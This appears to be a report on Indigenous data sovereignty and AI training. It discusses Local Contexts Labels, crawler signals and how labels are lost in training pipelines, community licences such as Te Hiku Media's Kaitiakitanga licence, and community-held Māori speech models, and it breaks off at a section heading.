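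Museums, archives and researchers cannot apply Labels, so they use Notices, which DataCite's *Local Contexts Notices and Labels* describes as placeholders until a community adds a Label. A TK or BC Notice warns that Indigenous rights may apply, Attribution Incomplete marks a faulty record, and Open to Collaborate invites communities to make contact. The Indianapolis Museum of Art has put three Notices on the record of a "birdstone" made between 1500 BCE and 500 CE. The record also lists the object as free of copyright in the United States, so a developer who checked only the copyright status would see no reason not to use it.

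Labels have no legal force. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, says this allows several communities to label the same item differently. That is a sensible way to record a disagreement, but a developer needs to know which Label to follow. If one community has marked an item as open to commercial use and another has reserved it for community use, the developer should follow the stricter Label until the two communities settle the matter.

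Labels can also conflict with licences. A recording might have both a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with credit and a Label that reserves it for community use. Anderson and colleagues say such conflicts arise because community expectations were previously missing from the record, and they recommend discussion. A curator can discuss a conflict, but an automated filter that looks for an open licence will accept the recording.

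Existing Labels may not make clear whether AI training is allowed either. The template in Local Contexts' *TK Non-Commercial (TK NC)* allows research, study, public presentation and use on non-commercial websites, but does not mention training. A university could reasonably read "research" as including training a language model. If it then published the weights under an open licence, a company could sell a product built on them. Communities can address this by adding a sentence about training to their own Label text, and those that have already issued Labels should consider doing so.

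Few communities use the system so far. Local Contexts' *Grounding Indigenous Rights* lists 51 communities, 58 institutions and 194 researchers on the Hub, the website where they create Labels and Notices. The system may become easier to adopt as other software supports the Hub. Local Contexts' *News and Resources* reports that Omeka, a program for publishing online collections, became the first certified partner in September 2025, and that a New Zealand repository for genomic data followed in 2026.

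#### The Passamaquoddy recordings

In March 1890 Jesse Walter Fewkes, an amateur anthropologist, recorded Passamaquoddy people in Maine on wax cylinders. These were the first recordings made on Native lands in the United States. They later went to Harvard University and then to the Library of Congress. The tribe received cassette copies in the early 1980s, but the cylinders were in such poor condition that the copies were unintelligible.

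New equipment made a better transfer of the recordings possible in 2014. The Library gave the tribe digital copies without asking for information in return, and elders began to identify the songs and singers. Speakers and elders agreed to public educational use of more than 70 per cent of the recordings, on the condition that the record include Passamaquoddy names and that there be no commercial use.

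An old catalogue entry titled "Passamaquoddy War Song; Trading Song" named a Harvard museum as the rights holder. According to the Sustainable Heritage Network, the entry that replaced it in spring 2018 lists two separate songs under their Passamaquoddy names, with Labels for attribution, outreach and non-commercial use. The tribe translated the title of each Label into its own language, and the translated title of the Attribution Label means "How it is Done".

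The copyright in these recordings has expired, so the Labels give users information that the copyright status does not. Anderson and colleagues report that the Library's technical changes were the fastest part of the work, while building the relationships took several years. The project covered 31 cylinders. The National Anthropological Archive alone holds 11,400 sound recordings, so most recordings will probably reach the web without Labels if institutions digitise them at their usual pace.

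AI developers would struggle to comply with even the mildest of the three Labels. An ordinary language model does not record which document a particular fact came from, so its developer cannot make it credit the Passamaquoddy whenever it draws on their songs. A system that looks up documents while answering could credit them if it stores the Label with the text.

### How a label appears in metadata

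DataCite registers permanent identifiers for research data and keeps a structured record for each one. Its instructions place Labels in the "Rights" field, alongside any copyright licence. A record for the winter story could look like this:

| DataCite field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Rights | "Local Contexts TK Seasonal", then the people's own text: "Tell this story only in winter. Do not use it to train AI models." |
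| rightsURI | Address of the story's project page on the Hub |
| rightsIdentifier | TK-S |
| rightsIdentifierScheme | Local Contexts |
| schemeURI | Address of the Local Contexts website |

A simple program can search for "TK-S" and set the item aside. It cannot apply the sentence about AI, because each community words its conditions differently, but a language model could easily read the sentence. Developers already use models to grade the quality of web pages, so they could also use them to read Labels.

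DataCite also lets a repository provide only a link to the Hub, without the text or the identifier. This saves work, but a copy that loses the link no longer includes any of the conditions. Repositories that can store the full text should do so.

Ocean Networks Canada, an ocean research organisation, tested this in practice. Its *Empowering Indigenous Communities in Data Governance Through Local Contexts* (2025) describes adding Labels to the organisation's DataCite records and to records in ISO 19115, a standard for geographic data. Communities would be able to change their Labels as their rules changed.

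*Implementing the CARE Principles for Datasets with Local Contexts Labels* (Ridsdale, 2025) describes a pilot of these Labels. Community partners overwhelmingly liked the idea, but none had the capacity to take part, so the organisation running the pilot used its own data and an invented "mock community". Its staff had to build parts of the metadata from scratch because few repositories had used Labels before. The pilot is good evidence that the software can carry Labels, but it provides no evidence about whether communities can keep them up to date or whether people who download the data obey them.

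### What IEEE 2890-2025 asks people to record

The labels are one organisation's system, but in November 2025 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards, published a more general standard for recording where Indigenous data come from. It covers historical collections as well as new data. Stephanie Russo Carroll, a co-author of the CARE Principles, chaired the group that wrote it, and Jane Anderson of Local Contexts was vice-chair. The group held two consultation webinars in 2023, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *IEEE Provenance*.

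IEEE (2025) describes its standard IEEE 2890-2025 as a common set of parameters for the provenance of Indigenous Peoples' data. Under the standard, users should disclose how Indigenous Peoples are connected to the data and include the information those peoples need to govern current and future uses. According to the fuller abstract, the record should also connect data to people and place and, where appropriate, make later benefit-sharing easier. The standard covers when, where and in what format to disclose this information, and how to embed it digitally so that different databases can exchange it.

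In the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process to codify world’s* (2025), Carroll explains provenance as a history of where data originated, how they moved and how they may have changed. For the winter story, this history would include the elder's people and homeland, the 1956 recording, the translation, the deposit in the archive and the 2009 web page. A developer could add when it crawled the page and which filters it applied. But a developer that starts from an unmarked web page can record only the last part, so archives have to supply the rest before anyone copies the page.

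The standard also counts devices, applications and algorithms as "data actors", along with people and organisations. It makes the people in charge responsible for what their machines do with the data, including whether those machines record its provenance. A company that followed the standard could not excuse a missing record by saying that a crawler had collected the page automatically.

IEEE 2890-2025 is a recommended practice, so nobody has to follow it unless a law, funder or contract requires it. The working group arranged free access to it for at least the first year. Carroll rightly calls provenance a first step. A developer could document every item in a training set perfectly and still have taken all of it without consent, though good records would at least let communities find out.

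### The signals crawlers read

A robots.txt file at the root of a website names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each should not visit. The convention dates from 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, formalised it in 2022, but compliance is still voluntary.

Robots.txt controls the collection of pages but not how they are used afterwards. An archive that wants to appear in search results but stay out of AI training can disallow the AI crawlers it knows by name and allow the search engines. This fails if a search company also trains on the pages it collected for search and offers no separate setting, or if a developer uses a new crawler the archive doesn't know about.

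Text-mining reservations deal with use more directly. European Union copyright law allows companies to mine works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved that use. The TDM Reservation Protocol, from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, lets a site mark its pages as reserved and link to its terms. The legal effect of such a reservation varies by country.

Several newer systems try to combine these functions. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force set up a working group on a common vocabulary for AI preferences, so that a site could allow one use and refuse another. That September the internet company Cloudflare introduced "content signals", which let a site use its robots.txt file to state separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training. Really Simple Licensing, which publishers and web companies launched the same month, adds a link to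 licence terms that may include payment.

These are improvements for a newspaper that owns its website and its articles. But they are poorly suited to a rule that limits sharing to winter or restricts who may hear a song, because their terms cover uses and prices, not seasons, ceremonies or family ownership.

#### Restrictions and compliance

The Data Provenance Initiative's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) measured how quickly websites were restricting AI's use of their content by auditing 14,000 web domains behind widely used training sets, including C4, a cleaned copy of part of Common Crawl. Within about a year, robots.txt restrictions grew to cover roughly 5 per cent of the text in C4 and 28 per cent of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of the text in C4. A site's robots.txt file and terms of service often conflicted,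 so a crawler that obeyed the file could still violate the terms.

That study measured what website owners asked for, not whether crawlers complied. Kim and colleagues tested compliance in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) by changing the robots.txt instructions on a university's websites and studying the visitor logs. Over 40 days they followed 130 bots that identified themselves. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

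One university's logs cannot give a compliance rate for the whole web, and bots that hide their identity are harder to study. But the direction of the result is discouraging for communities, because a people protecting restricted material would need the strictest instruction, a complete refusal.

### How a labelled page loses its label

A crawler that copies the Library of Congress page for one of the Passamaquoddy songs saves the page's code, which may include the Labels' names, their text and links to their icons. A simple crawler will miss the Labels if the site loads them with a separate script, and it will also miss any rights information that exists only in a separate catalogue file.

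The developer's software then extracts the main text from the code. The Label is most likely to disappear at this step. The software removes menus, images, links and other elements outside the main text so that the model will not learn from them, and a short block of rights information beside an icon looks much like one of these elements. The description of the song remains because it is a normal English paragraph.

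If the Label's text survives extraction, the language and quality filters process it like any other text. Some developers also delete passages that recur on many pages. The tribe would probably use the same wording for many of its recordings, since consistent labels help human readers, so this step could remove the repeated wording and keep each song's unique description.

At best, the Label reaches pretraining intact, and the model learns to predict the word "non-commercial" as it does every other word on the page. Pretraining does not turn the Label into an instruction to the developer, so the developer can still sell the model.

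A developer could also collect the recording itself without the catalogue page where the Labels appear. Someone building a speech model, as OpenAI did with Whisper, looks for audio files with matching transcripts and has little use for that page.

Developers could prevent most of these losses by checking for Labels before they extract the text. Hub links follow a standard pattern, so a basic search would find them in the saved page code. Developers could then store each Label in a separate field that stays with the document through every filter, and exclude the document from any use the Label does not allow. Software can also look up the current version of a Label through the Hub's open interface. This would take an engineering team days rather than months.

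### Site owners, copies and collective rights

Even if crawlers complied better with robots.txt, the website's operator would still decide what the file contains. The Library controls its file, although the Passamaquoddy have authority over the songs. A community with a few pages on a university's website usually cannot edit the file either, because crawlers look for it only at the root of the site, which the university controls.

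Wikipedia presents the same problem on a larger scale, since volunteers write about First Nations ceremonies and histories on a site that no First Nation controls. Wikimedia Australia's *Respecting First Nations knowledge on Wikimedia platforms* (2026) introduces a guide for contributors developed through an Indigenous-led process. Contributors who follow it may leave restricted knowledge out of articles. This would protect that knowledge far better than a crawler signal, because Wikipedia's open licence allows others to copy its articles.

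Site-level signals also apply only to the site that sets them. If the university archive blocks every AI crawler, the homework site's copy of the winter story will remain available. The homework site's owner may be happy to admit crawlers and could even use a licensing signal to charge for the story. Even with the signal working as designed, the elder's people would have no part in the transaction.

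A list based on content would suit collective rights better. A people could register restricted passages, and developers could look for them in every document, regardless of source. Developers already screen for test questions this way. To avoid handing over the passages themselves, the people could convert each short run of words into a digital fingerprint, a short code from which the words are hard to recover, and share only the codes. This would catch copies with the same wording but miss paraphrases and new translations. Developers would also have to trust that a registered passage belongs to the people who registered it.

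### Finding material that nobody has labelled

A people can label or register only the data it knows about. Brown, West and colleagues, five researchers at New Zealand institutions, argue in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) that the country's universities have no internal means of tracking the Māori research data they hold, so neither the universities nor Māori know how much exists. The paper is conceptual and does not include an inventory.

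Brown and colleagues want metadata to record the origins and relationships of each data set, and to show Māori authority and conditions of use when someone first discovers it. For sensitive material, the catalogue entry itself should sometimes be visible only to the tribe concerned, because a public list of restricted recordings would help anyone who wanted to take them.

#### IKTRACE

Searching by hand through millions of documents is impractical, so researchers have begun to automate the work. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds references to Indigenous knowledge in academic writing. The team developed the system's nine categories with Inuit partners, starting from a workshop on muskoxen in Cambridge Bay, Nunavut, in January 2024. The categories include governance, food, health, land and knowledge holders.

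The team applied it to 417 public documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages in all. One program searched for names of people, communities, organisations and places. A second compared each sentence with groups of typical terms and kept the sentences with a similar meaning. A commercial service based on language models extracted details under ten headings, such as traditional territory and Inuit law. The system then put keywords from all three into a linked database.

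| Method | Items found | Expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Names and other terms | More than 100,000 | 94.87% accepted, in a review of 20% of the items |
| Similar sentences | More than 6,500 | 65% in the correct category and 78% useful to communities, in a sample of 105 |
| Language model extraction | More than 64,000 | No accuracy figure, but some false or misattributed relationships |

The highest figure is for the easiest task, recognising Indigenous organisations such as the Inuit Circumpolar Council. Recognising a passage of traditional knowledge is much harder, and on passages the system chose the wrong category about a third of the time. Researchers who work closely with communities reviewed the results, and the team plans to have community members check them next. The figures cover only what the system found, so they don't measure how much it missed.

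Finding Indigenous data in a general web crawl would be even harder, because Azin and colleagues chose documents already likely to contain it. Suppose one web page in 1,000 contains Indigenous knowledge, and a detector finds 90 per cent of those pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million pages, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about one flagged page in twelve would be relevant. Communities could not review results like these at web scale. The detector would also probably miss the homework site's copy of the winter story if that page did not name the elder's people.

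#### Detection as a guide for extraction

A tool that finds Indigenous knowledge to protect it can also help someone take it. A drug company could search for plant remedies, and an AI developer could search for rare text to improve its coverage. Azin and colleagues used only public literature and say this intentionally excludes sacred knowledge, but that approach won't always work, because collectors published plenty of restricted material without permission, including the Navajo dry paintings.

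The team has also made its data and code public. The code adds little risk, since any large AI company could build a similar tool. An organised collection of results is more sensitive, because it saves an outsider the work of searching through thousands of pages. The release came before the planned community review, and it would have been safer to hold the review first.

Developers can use detection with less risk by running it on the training data they already hold and sending the results privately to the peoples concerned. Those peoples could then correct mistakes, add Labels or refuse further use. Developers should not publish the results or use them to select more training data while waiting for a reply.

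## Community licences and community-held models

Labels and crawler signals work only if developers act on them. A community can rely less on developers by keeping its recordings on its own machines and by training and running a model itself. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that criticised Whisper, does both and has written its own licence for its data and tools.

### The Kaitiakitanga licence

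The licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship (a *kaitiaki* is a guardian). Te Hiku Media has several versions for different tools. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers an application programming interface (API), a service to which other programs send recordings, for example to turn speech into text. Users receive the result but never the model.

Te Hiku says in the preamble that it restricts access because most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so simply opening its tools and data would help others to colonise Māori digitally. This argument is convincing for raw recordings, because a large company can turn a few hundred hours of speech into a product while a village school can do little with the same files. It is less convincing for a finished tool, which the school could use as easily as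 the company.

#### Who the guardian is

Te Hiku Media (in full, Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika) retains guardianship of the API. People who submit recordings to the service retain guardianship of those recordings. They may let Te Hiku use the recordings to improve the service if the *tikanga* (customs and protocols) attached to them allow it. A tribal radio station can therefore have an interview transcribed without giving Te Hiku any right to train on it.

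The same rule applies to Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription website, under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*. Rongo, a pronunciation app, has a different rule, under which Te Hiku collects nothing unless the user chooses to share a recording. Users who share one make Te Hiku the guardian of the recording, the model's scores for it and their progress in the app. Te Hiku may use this data to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, but only in keeping with the licence's values and the revival of the language.

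These clauses treat whoever uploads a recording as its guardian, which will sometimes be wrong. A student who uploads her grandfather's account of a burial cave isn't the only person with duties towards it. The reference to tikanga gives her a reason to consult her relatives first, but the software can't verify whether she did.

#### Which uses Te Hiku bars

According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), the API licence prohibits surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora (collections of text or speech), mining Māori data, and anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. The Kaituhi licence also forbids using the website to build Māori data sets or language models.

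Without the rule about corpora, a company could send thousands of hours of Māori radio through the service and train a rival recogniser on the recordings and their transcripts. It would not need to ask for Te Hiku's archive.

A court could probably decide whether a customer had used the API to track somebody. The final prohibition is much vaguer because Te Mana Raraunga wrote its principles as general statements. An honest customer could misjudge what they rule out, and in practice Te Hiku would have to interpret them. This suits a guardian but gives a cautious business less certainty than a list of specific uses would.

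#### How permission works

A Creative Commons licence lets anyone use a work immediately if they follow its terms, whereas the Kaitiakitanga licence gives nobody permission in advance. Te Hiku may grant access to people whose intentions fit Māori tikanga and values. Kukutai reports that everyone who wants to use the API must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for the prohibited purposes.

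Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) warns that the organisation's team is too small to answer every request, and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support their work on language revival. This will frustrate some well-meaning applicants, but no one gets access without a reply.

Te Hiku also holds copyright in the licence text and requires anyone who wants to reuse it to get approval. The Lab, a New Zealand government design team, obtained that approval for cultural content it had developed, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. Taiuru has proposed five further Māori licences based on Te Hiku's. Requiring approval slows adoption, but it also stops companies from using the Kaitiakitanga name for terms that no Māori body has seen.

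Te Hiku calls its licence a "living license" that will change as necessary, and keeps the earlier versions public. People who share recordings are therefore trusting Te Hiku's future judgement as well as the current wording. RNZ notes that Te Hiku belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) of the Far North. Members of those iwi therefore have some way to hold it to account, but a contributor from the South Island has much less ability to do so.

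### What makes a community licence enforceable

The signed agreement makes the API licence an ordinary contract, but Te Hiku's best protection is its control of the server. If it finds a customer breaking the rules, it can cut off access the same day without going to court. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) accordingly treats withholding a model's weights as a method of governance on a par with written rules.

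Rongo processes speech on the user's phone, which is good for privacy because recordings never have to leave it. But the software that assesses the speech has to be on the phone too, where a skilled user might be able to copy it. With the API, the model stays in Kaitāia, but people must send their recordings to Te Hiku.

If a customer passed its transcripts to another company that had signed nothing, Te Hiku would have to rely on copyright or other general law, possibly in a foreign court. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy.

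#### The Nwulite Obodo licence and other African terms

The Nwulite Obodo licence grew out of a copyright problem with a data set of missionary text. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, had been using JW300, which was taken from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The site's copyright notice excluded text and data mining, so legal advisers told the researchers to stop. One of the advisers recalls in the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *The NOODL license* that the researchers asked how an American company could own the copyright in text in African languages. The researchers abandoned JW300 and began collecting their own data, which they then had to decide how to license.

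Two groups specialising in law and one in data science then wrote the licence together, according to CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*. Okorie and Omino (2025) explain in *Addressing inequitable openness in licences for sharing African data and datasets* that its terms depend on where users are and how developed their economies are, and include duties to share benefits. A university in Nairobi and a technology company in California can therefore face different conditions for the same recordings. The Mozilla Foundation and Meta helped fund the work.

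A court can determine where a company is registered much more easily than whether its intentions fit tikanga. But a large company could use a local subsidiary or research partner to get the better terms. The licence also applies to data that people download, so the group that issued it may not know who has a copy and can't switch off access as Te Hiku can.

A university that releases recordings under the Nwulite Obodo licence still needs permission from the community it recorded, as it would with any other licence. The licence is still an experiment, and Tarkowski (2026) studies it as one in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*.

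The Esethu framework, from South Africa, combines a licence with a plan for maintaining the data. Its developers tested it with recordings of people reading aloud in isiXhosa, and want licensing income to pay for more recordings. This could make a data set less dependent on grants, but like other community licences, it is hard to enforce once somebody has downloaded the files.

The Mozilla Data Collective addresses part of this weakness. Communities and other data holders use the platform to publish data sets under terms they choose, and users accept those terms before downloading. The data holder can then show that a particular user agreed to the terms, which is difficult when a licence is only a text file beside a public download. The platform can close the account of a user who breaks the terms, but it can't retrieve files already downloaded.

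A community with sensitive recordings should therefore keep them on its own server and let approved users run specific jobs there. It could require registration to download material that it wants others to use under conditions. Public release under a licence is suitable only if the community could tolerate someone ignoring the terms.

#### The open-source objection

Under the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition, an open-source licence may not discriminate against any group of people or field of work. The Kaitiakitanga licence restricts fields of work, and the Nwulite Obodo licence treats groups differently, so neither would qualify. Open-data advocates apply similar rules to data.

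A developer can easily combine a hundred data sets that share the same open licence, but may be unable to satisfy a hundred different sets of conditions at once. Vague restrictions also tend to deter careful users more than careless ones. Open licences let anyone continue a project after its founders run out of money.

Te Hiku and similar projects also raise a question of fairness, because they build on software that other people gave away. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that Te Hiku first used Mozilla's DeepSpeech and later moved to an Nvidia toolkit, both open source. The programmers who wrote these tools could reasonably ask why Te Hiku doesn't share its models on the same terms.

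Programmers who publish code are giving away their own work. Te Hiku's models come from the voices of elders and thousands of other speakers who contributed for the benefit of Māori, so Te Hiku has no comparable right to give the results to everyone. Te Hiku doesn't need to call its models open source, and doing so would be misleading.

Some people in the open movement now accept much of this. In *Angela Oduor Lungati on rethinking openness in the age of AI*, Lungati writes that her organisation's instinct is still to open its data sets. But she argues that the old assumptions about openness don't fully hold for AI, because releasing data without safeguards can let others take its value and return nothing.

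Garrido-Merchán borrows a useful distinction from the economist Elinor Ostrom. In an open-access pasture anyone may graze any number of animals, while in a commons a defined group sets the rules and checks that people follow them. Ostrom found many commons that had lasted for centuries. A pasture is an imperfect comparison for recordings, because copying a recording doesn't use it up. But the labour of checking and hosting recordings can run out, and so can people's willingness to make more.

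The most serious worry for communities is losing a steward. A Māori archive that only one organisation can operate could become unusable if that organisation closed. Te Hiku and others could reduce this risk by naming a successor guardian in the licence, without opening the data to everyone.

### Te Hiku's speech recogniser

Te Hiku began digitising its broadcasts well before the current interest in AI. In 2013 it met local elders, who agreed that it should put its stories online. It built its own platform, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"), because global platforms require users to sign over some rights to what they upload. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that the platform includes about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century.

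Transcribing the archive by hand took too long, so in 2016 Te Hiku started work on speech recognition. It first invited elders to the station to read phrases aloud, but needed many more voices, so it ran a public campaign. More than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases in ten days. This produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech, which Te Hiku collected under the Kaitiakitanga licence.

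According to Lee, the resulting models transcribe te reo Māori with 92 per cent accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82 per cent. Lee was writing for Nvidia, which supplied the chips and software, but Te Hiku's own figures are similar. Leoni and colleagues report that its word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. Te Hiku also changed the model's architecture, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the extra data.

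An error rate of 10 per cent is far below the 38.5 per cent that Whisper scored for Māori on the FLEURS test. The two figures come from different recordings, and Te Hiku designed its own test, so they don't measure the gap precisely. The bilingual result is weaker. If accuracy means the share of words the model gets right, it gets nearly one word in five wrong, and a transcript with that many errors needs careful editing.

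#### A release that Te Hiku held back

Leoni and colleagues also describe how Te Hiku decides whether a model is fit to release. One version lost text whenever a new speaker joined a conversation. The language specialists compiled an hour of radio news with frequent changes of speaker, and the engineers trained a new model on clips of different speakers joined together. This mostly fixed the fault and lowered the error rate.

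But the specialists noticed that the new model was worse at the local dialect. Many native speakers in Northland pronounce "wh" as "h", though they still write "wh". Earlier models had handled this correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as the meaningless "haka mua".

Te Hiku refused to release the model even though its overall score had improved. The team suspected that 930 added hours of English had strengthened the link between the sound and the letter "h". It added about 90 hours of Māori speech with plenty of regional variation and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switches between languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the error rate further. The team left a confusion between two tense markers unfixed for the time being, because either word could be grammatical.

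A general developer looking only at the average score would probably have released the first version. Te Hiku's specialists recognised that the fault would misrepresent the five iwi they answer to. This is the best evidence in Te Hiku's work that control over a model affects its quality, and it required only two or three language specialists working with three or four engineers.

### The Waikato voice

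Te Hiku has also made a synthetic Māori voice, but it has a distinctly northern accent. The University of Waikato's *A new reo Māori AI Voice* describes an alternative for the iwi of Waikato or Maniapoto if they want a voice of their own. Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng built it in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect, using recordings of Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher who agreed to be its speaker.

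Reports differ on how much Katipa recorded. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026) gives about ten hours "a day", or roughly 2,200 sentences. Laurie Winkless reports in *IEEE Spectrum* (May 2026) that Katipa first read 4.5 hours of passages from books, then recorded lists of sentences and rare words. After cleaning, 7 hours and 45 minutes remained, which were used to train the voice. The ten hours are probably the total before cleaning, since recording ten hours every day would have produced far more.

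Vowel length changes the meaning of Māori words. For example, *keke* means cake and *kēkē* means armpit. Eng got much better results by converting the text into sounds before training than by giving the model plain letters. He compared three open-source systems and chose Piper, which can run offline on a local computer.

The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78 per cent, or about one word in fifteen. The team also played human and synthetic speech to 68 fluent speakers, who told them apart 65 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives, which makes the result more impressive. Neither figure measures how well the voice reproduces the dialect. The team relied on a professional evaluator to rate its pronunciation, naturalness and expressiveness.

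Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules, but from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, because her ancestors handed it down and she protects it for her grandchildren. He has therefore not released the model. Winkless reports that Keegan was discussing its custody with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three iwi to which Katipa belongs, because he thinks they should be its guardians instead of the university.

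It would have been better to settle this before recording began, since the iwi are now discussing something that already exists. Still, Katipa agreed to the project and was paid, and the iwi can still refuse a public release. The people who read scripture for the recordings that Meta used had neither opportunity. The iwi should also agree with Katipa on which words nobody may use her voice to say, because a guardian could misuse it as easily as a company.

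### Containment in Brazil

Researchers from IBM and the University of São Paulo built translators and writing tools for languages including Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu. They did not release the data or the models publicly, a practice they call containment.

Containment prevents the loss of control that followed the release of Whisper, because nobody outside the project can build a product on the models or search them for restricted material. It also lets researchers experiment with a language before anyone knows whether a tool would be useful, without committing its speakers to a public release.

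When a laboratory withholds a model, other researchers can't check the results, and communities that might want to use the tools can't. More importantly, the laboratory still has the model. Withholding it protects a people from outsiders, but the people control the model only if they can decide when the laboratory may use, share or delete it. Researchers should put those rights in writing at the start, because a company's priorities can change and staff leave.

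### Consent to training and control of the model

Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, published in September, argue that someone can agree to the use of their work in training and still have no say over the model. They distinguish three layers of control:

- **Storage** concerns where the files are and who can reach them.
- **Circulation** concerns the terms on which work moves, including credit, payment and the right to withdraw it.
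- **Learning** concerns who may train a model, on what data and machines, and who may then use, change or share the model.

Their main target is federated learning, in which each phone trains on its owner's data and sends only its adjustments to the model back to a central server, which combines them. The raw data never leave the phones, but the organisation that runs the server usually owns the model. A company could train a Māori speech recogniser this way and truthfully say it had never collected a recording, but Māori would have no more control over the recogniser than they have over Whisper.

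Perry and colleagues draw their cases from artists' groups. In the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that began when a gallery closed in 2023, each studio keeps its own archive and members vote on stewardship every quarter. For the Choral Data Trust, 15 British choirs agreed to record a data set for training, with a steward to look after it. But the choirs don't decide who may adapt the resulting models or what happens to the models after the exhibition they were made for.

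The paper concludes that creators have established control over storage and circulation but not over learning. That may be true of artists, but Te Hiku also controls learning, because it trains its own models, decides which to release and sets the terms of use. Speech projects differ considerably in their arrangements for these three layers.

| Project | Storage | Circulation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
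| Whisper | OpenAI | Māori set no terms | OpenAI trained the model, and anyone may download it |
| Choral Data Trust | An appointed steward | Terms agreed with the choirs | Outside partners train models without the choirs' control |
| Te Hiku's recogniser | Te Hiku's own platform | Kaitiakitanga licence | Te Hiku trains, tests and runs the model |
| Waikato voice | The university, while it talks to three iwi | No public release | The university trained the model, and the iwi may become its guardians |
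| Brazilian tools | The researchers | No public release | The researchers control the models |

Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* names the Māori Language Commission as the first guardian of the word list behind Google Maps' Māori voice for place names, and describes plans for a wider group of custodians for the data. This gives the commission control over the list, but Google still runs the product that speaks the words. The commission should also ask for a say over other uses of the voice.

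A community doesn't always need to own a model to have a say in how it learns. It could require a company to seek fresh consent before major releases, and it could make its permission depend on the quality of the tools. Conditions for reusing recordings that RNZ published in connection with Te Hiku include a review of how well the tools handle dialect and names no longer in use. Such terms would give the community some control without the cost of running a data centre, but only if it can inspect what the company does.

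### Money, machines and the gap to general-purpose models

The New Zealand government awarded Te Hiku NZ$13 million for its Papa Reo language platform, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. RNZ reports that the funding runs for seven years, from 2020 to 2027, an average of just under NZ$1.9 million a year. That is a small sum for the AI industry, but few Indigenous broadcasters could raise it. Te Hiku also started with decades of recordings, whereas a people with a few hundred speakers may have almost none.

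The Waikato voice cost much less to run but depended on gifts. University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) describes an unexpected email from Google offering money without conditions. The university hasn't disclosed the amount. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated hosting and computing power for one year. Because Piper can run on a local machine, the iwi could keep using the voice after that year, but they would need someone to maintain it.

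Outside technology is harder to avoid. Te Hiku trains its models on eight Nvidia chips in a building in the far north. It can use the chips without giving Nvidia its recordings or model weights. A change in chip prices or export rules could prevent Te Hiku from training its next model, but it would still have the current one.

A community's own language model can still depend on outside companies through its training data. Keegan hopes that individual iwi will eventually have their own language models, in their own dialects. A University of Waikato report lists the training data for an earlier trial of a Māori language model, including the Bible, historic newspapers, part of the parliamentary record and about 30 per cent of Alpaca, a set of English instructions generated by OpenAI's software. The team translated the Alpaca material with Google Translate. A model trained on this data learns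 some of its Māori from Google and some of how to answer from OpenAI, even if it runs entirely on a Māori server.

The team resorted to this because text is scarce. At an assumed 9,000 words an hour and two tokens a word, Te Hiku's 5,000 hours of speech would come to about 90 million tokens. JoyAI-LLM Flash, not a particularly large model, was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, about 230,000 times as many. No iwi could match that with its own material, so a community that wants a general assistant will almost certainly have to adapt a model that someone else trained on scraped data.

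Te Hiku declined to deploy its tuned version of Whisper, but other communities could reasonably decide differently. Refusing to build on a scraped model doesn't remove anyone's data from it. ChatGPT also already writes fluent Māori, so people who want help in the language will use it if there is no alternative. Adapting a downloaded model would at least keep these people's questions on a server the community controls.

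Combining community-held and outside models is more practical for now. But if a community's speech recogniser transcribes an elder's story and passes the text to an outside chatbot for a summary, the story goes to the company that the community had kept out of its archive. To avoid this, the community would have to produce the summary on its own server too, or use the chatbot only for material it is willing to share.

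## Withdrawing data after a model has been trained

A community that runs its own model can switch it off or retrain it without a disputed recording, but it can only ask a company that runs a model to do the same. Return clauses in research agreements, and deletion demands like the one from the Algonquian editors, cover files but not the weights of a model already trained on them. Perry and colleagues point out that members of the TRANSFER Data Trust can withdraw work from its archive but have no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model.

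### What withdrawal could mean

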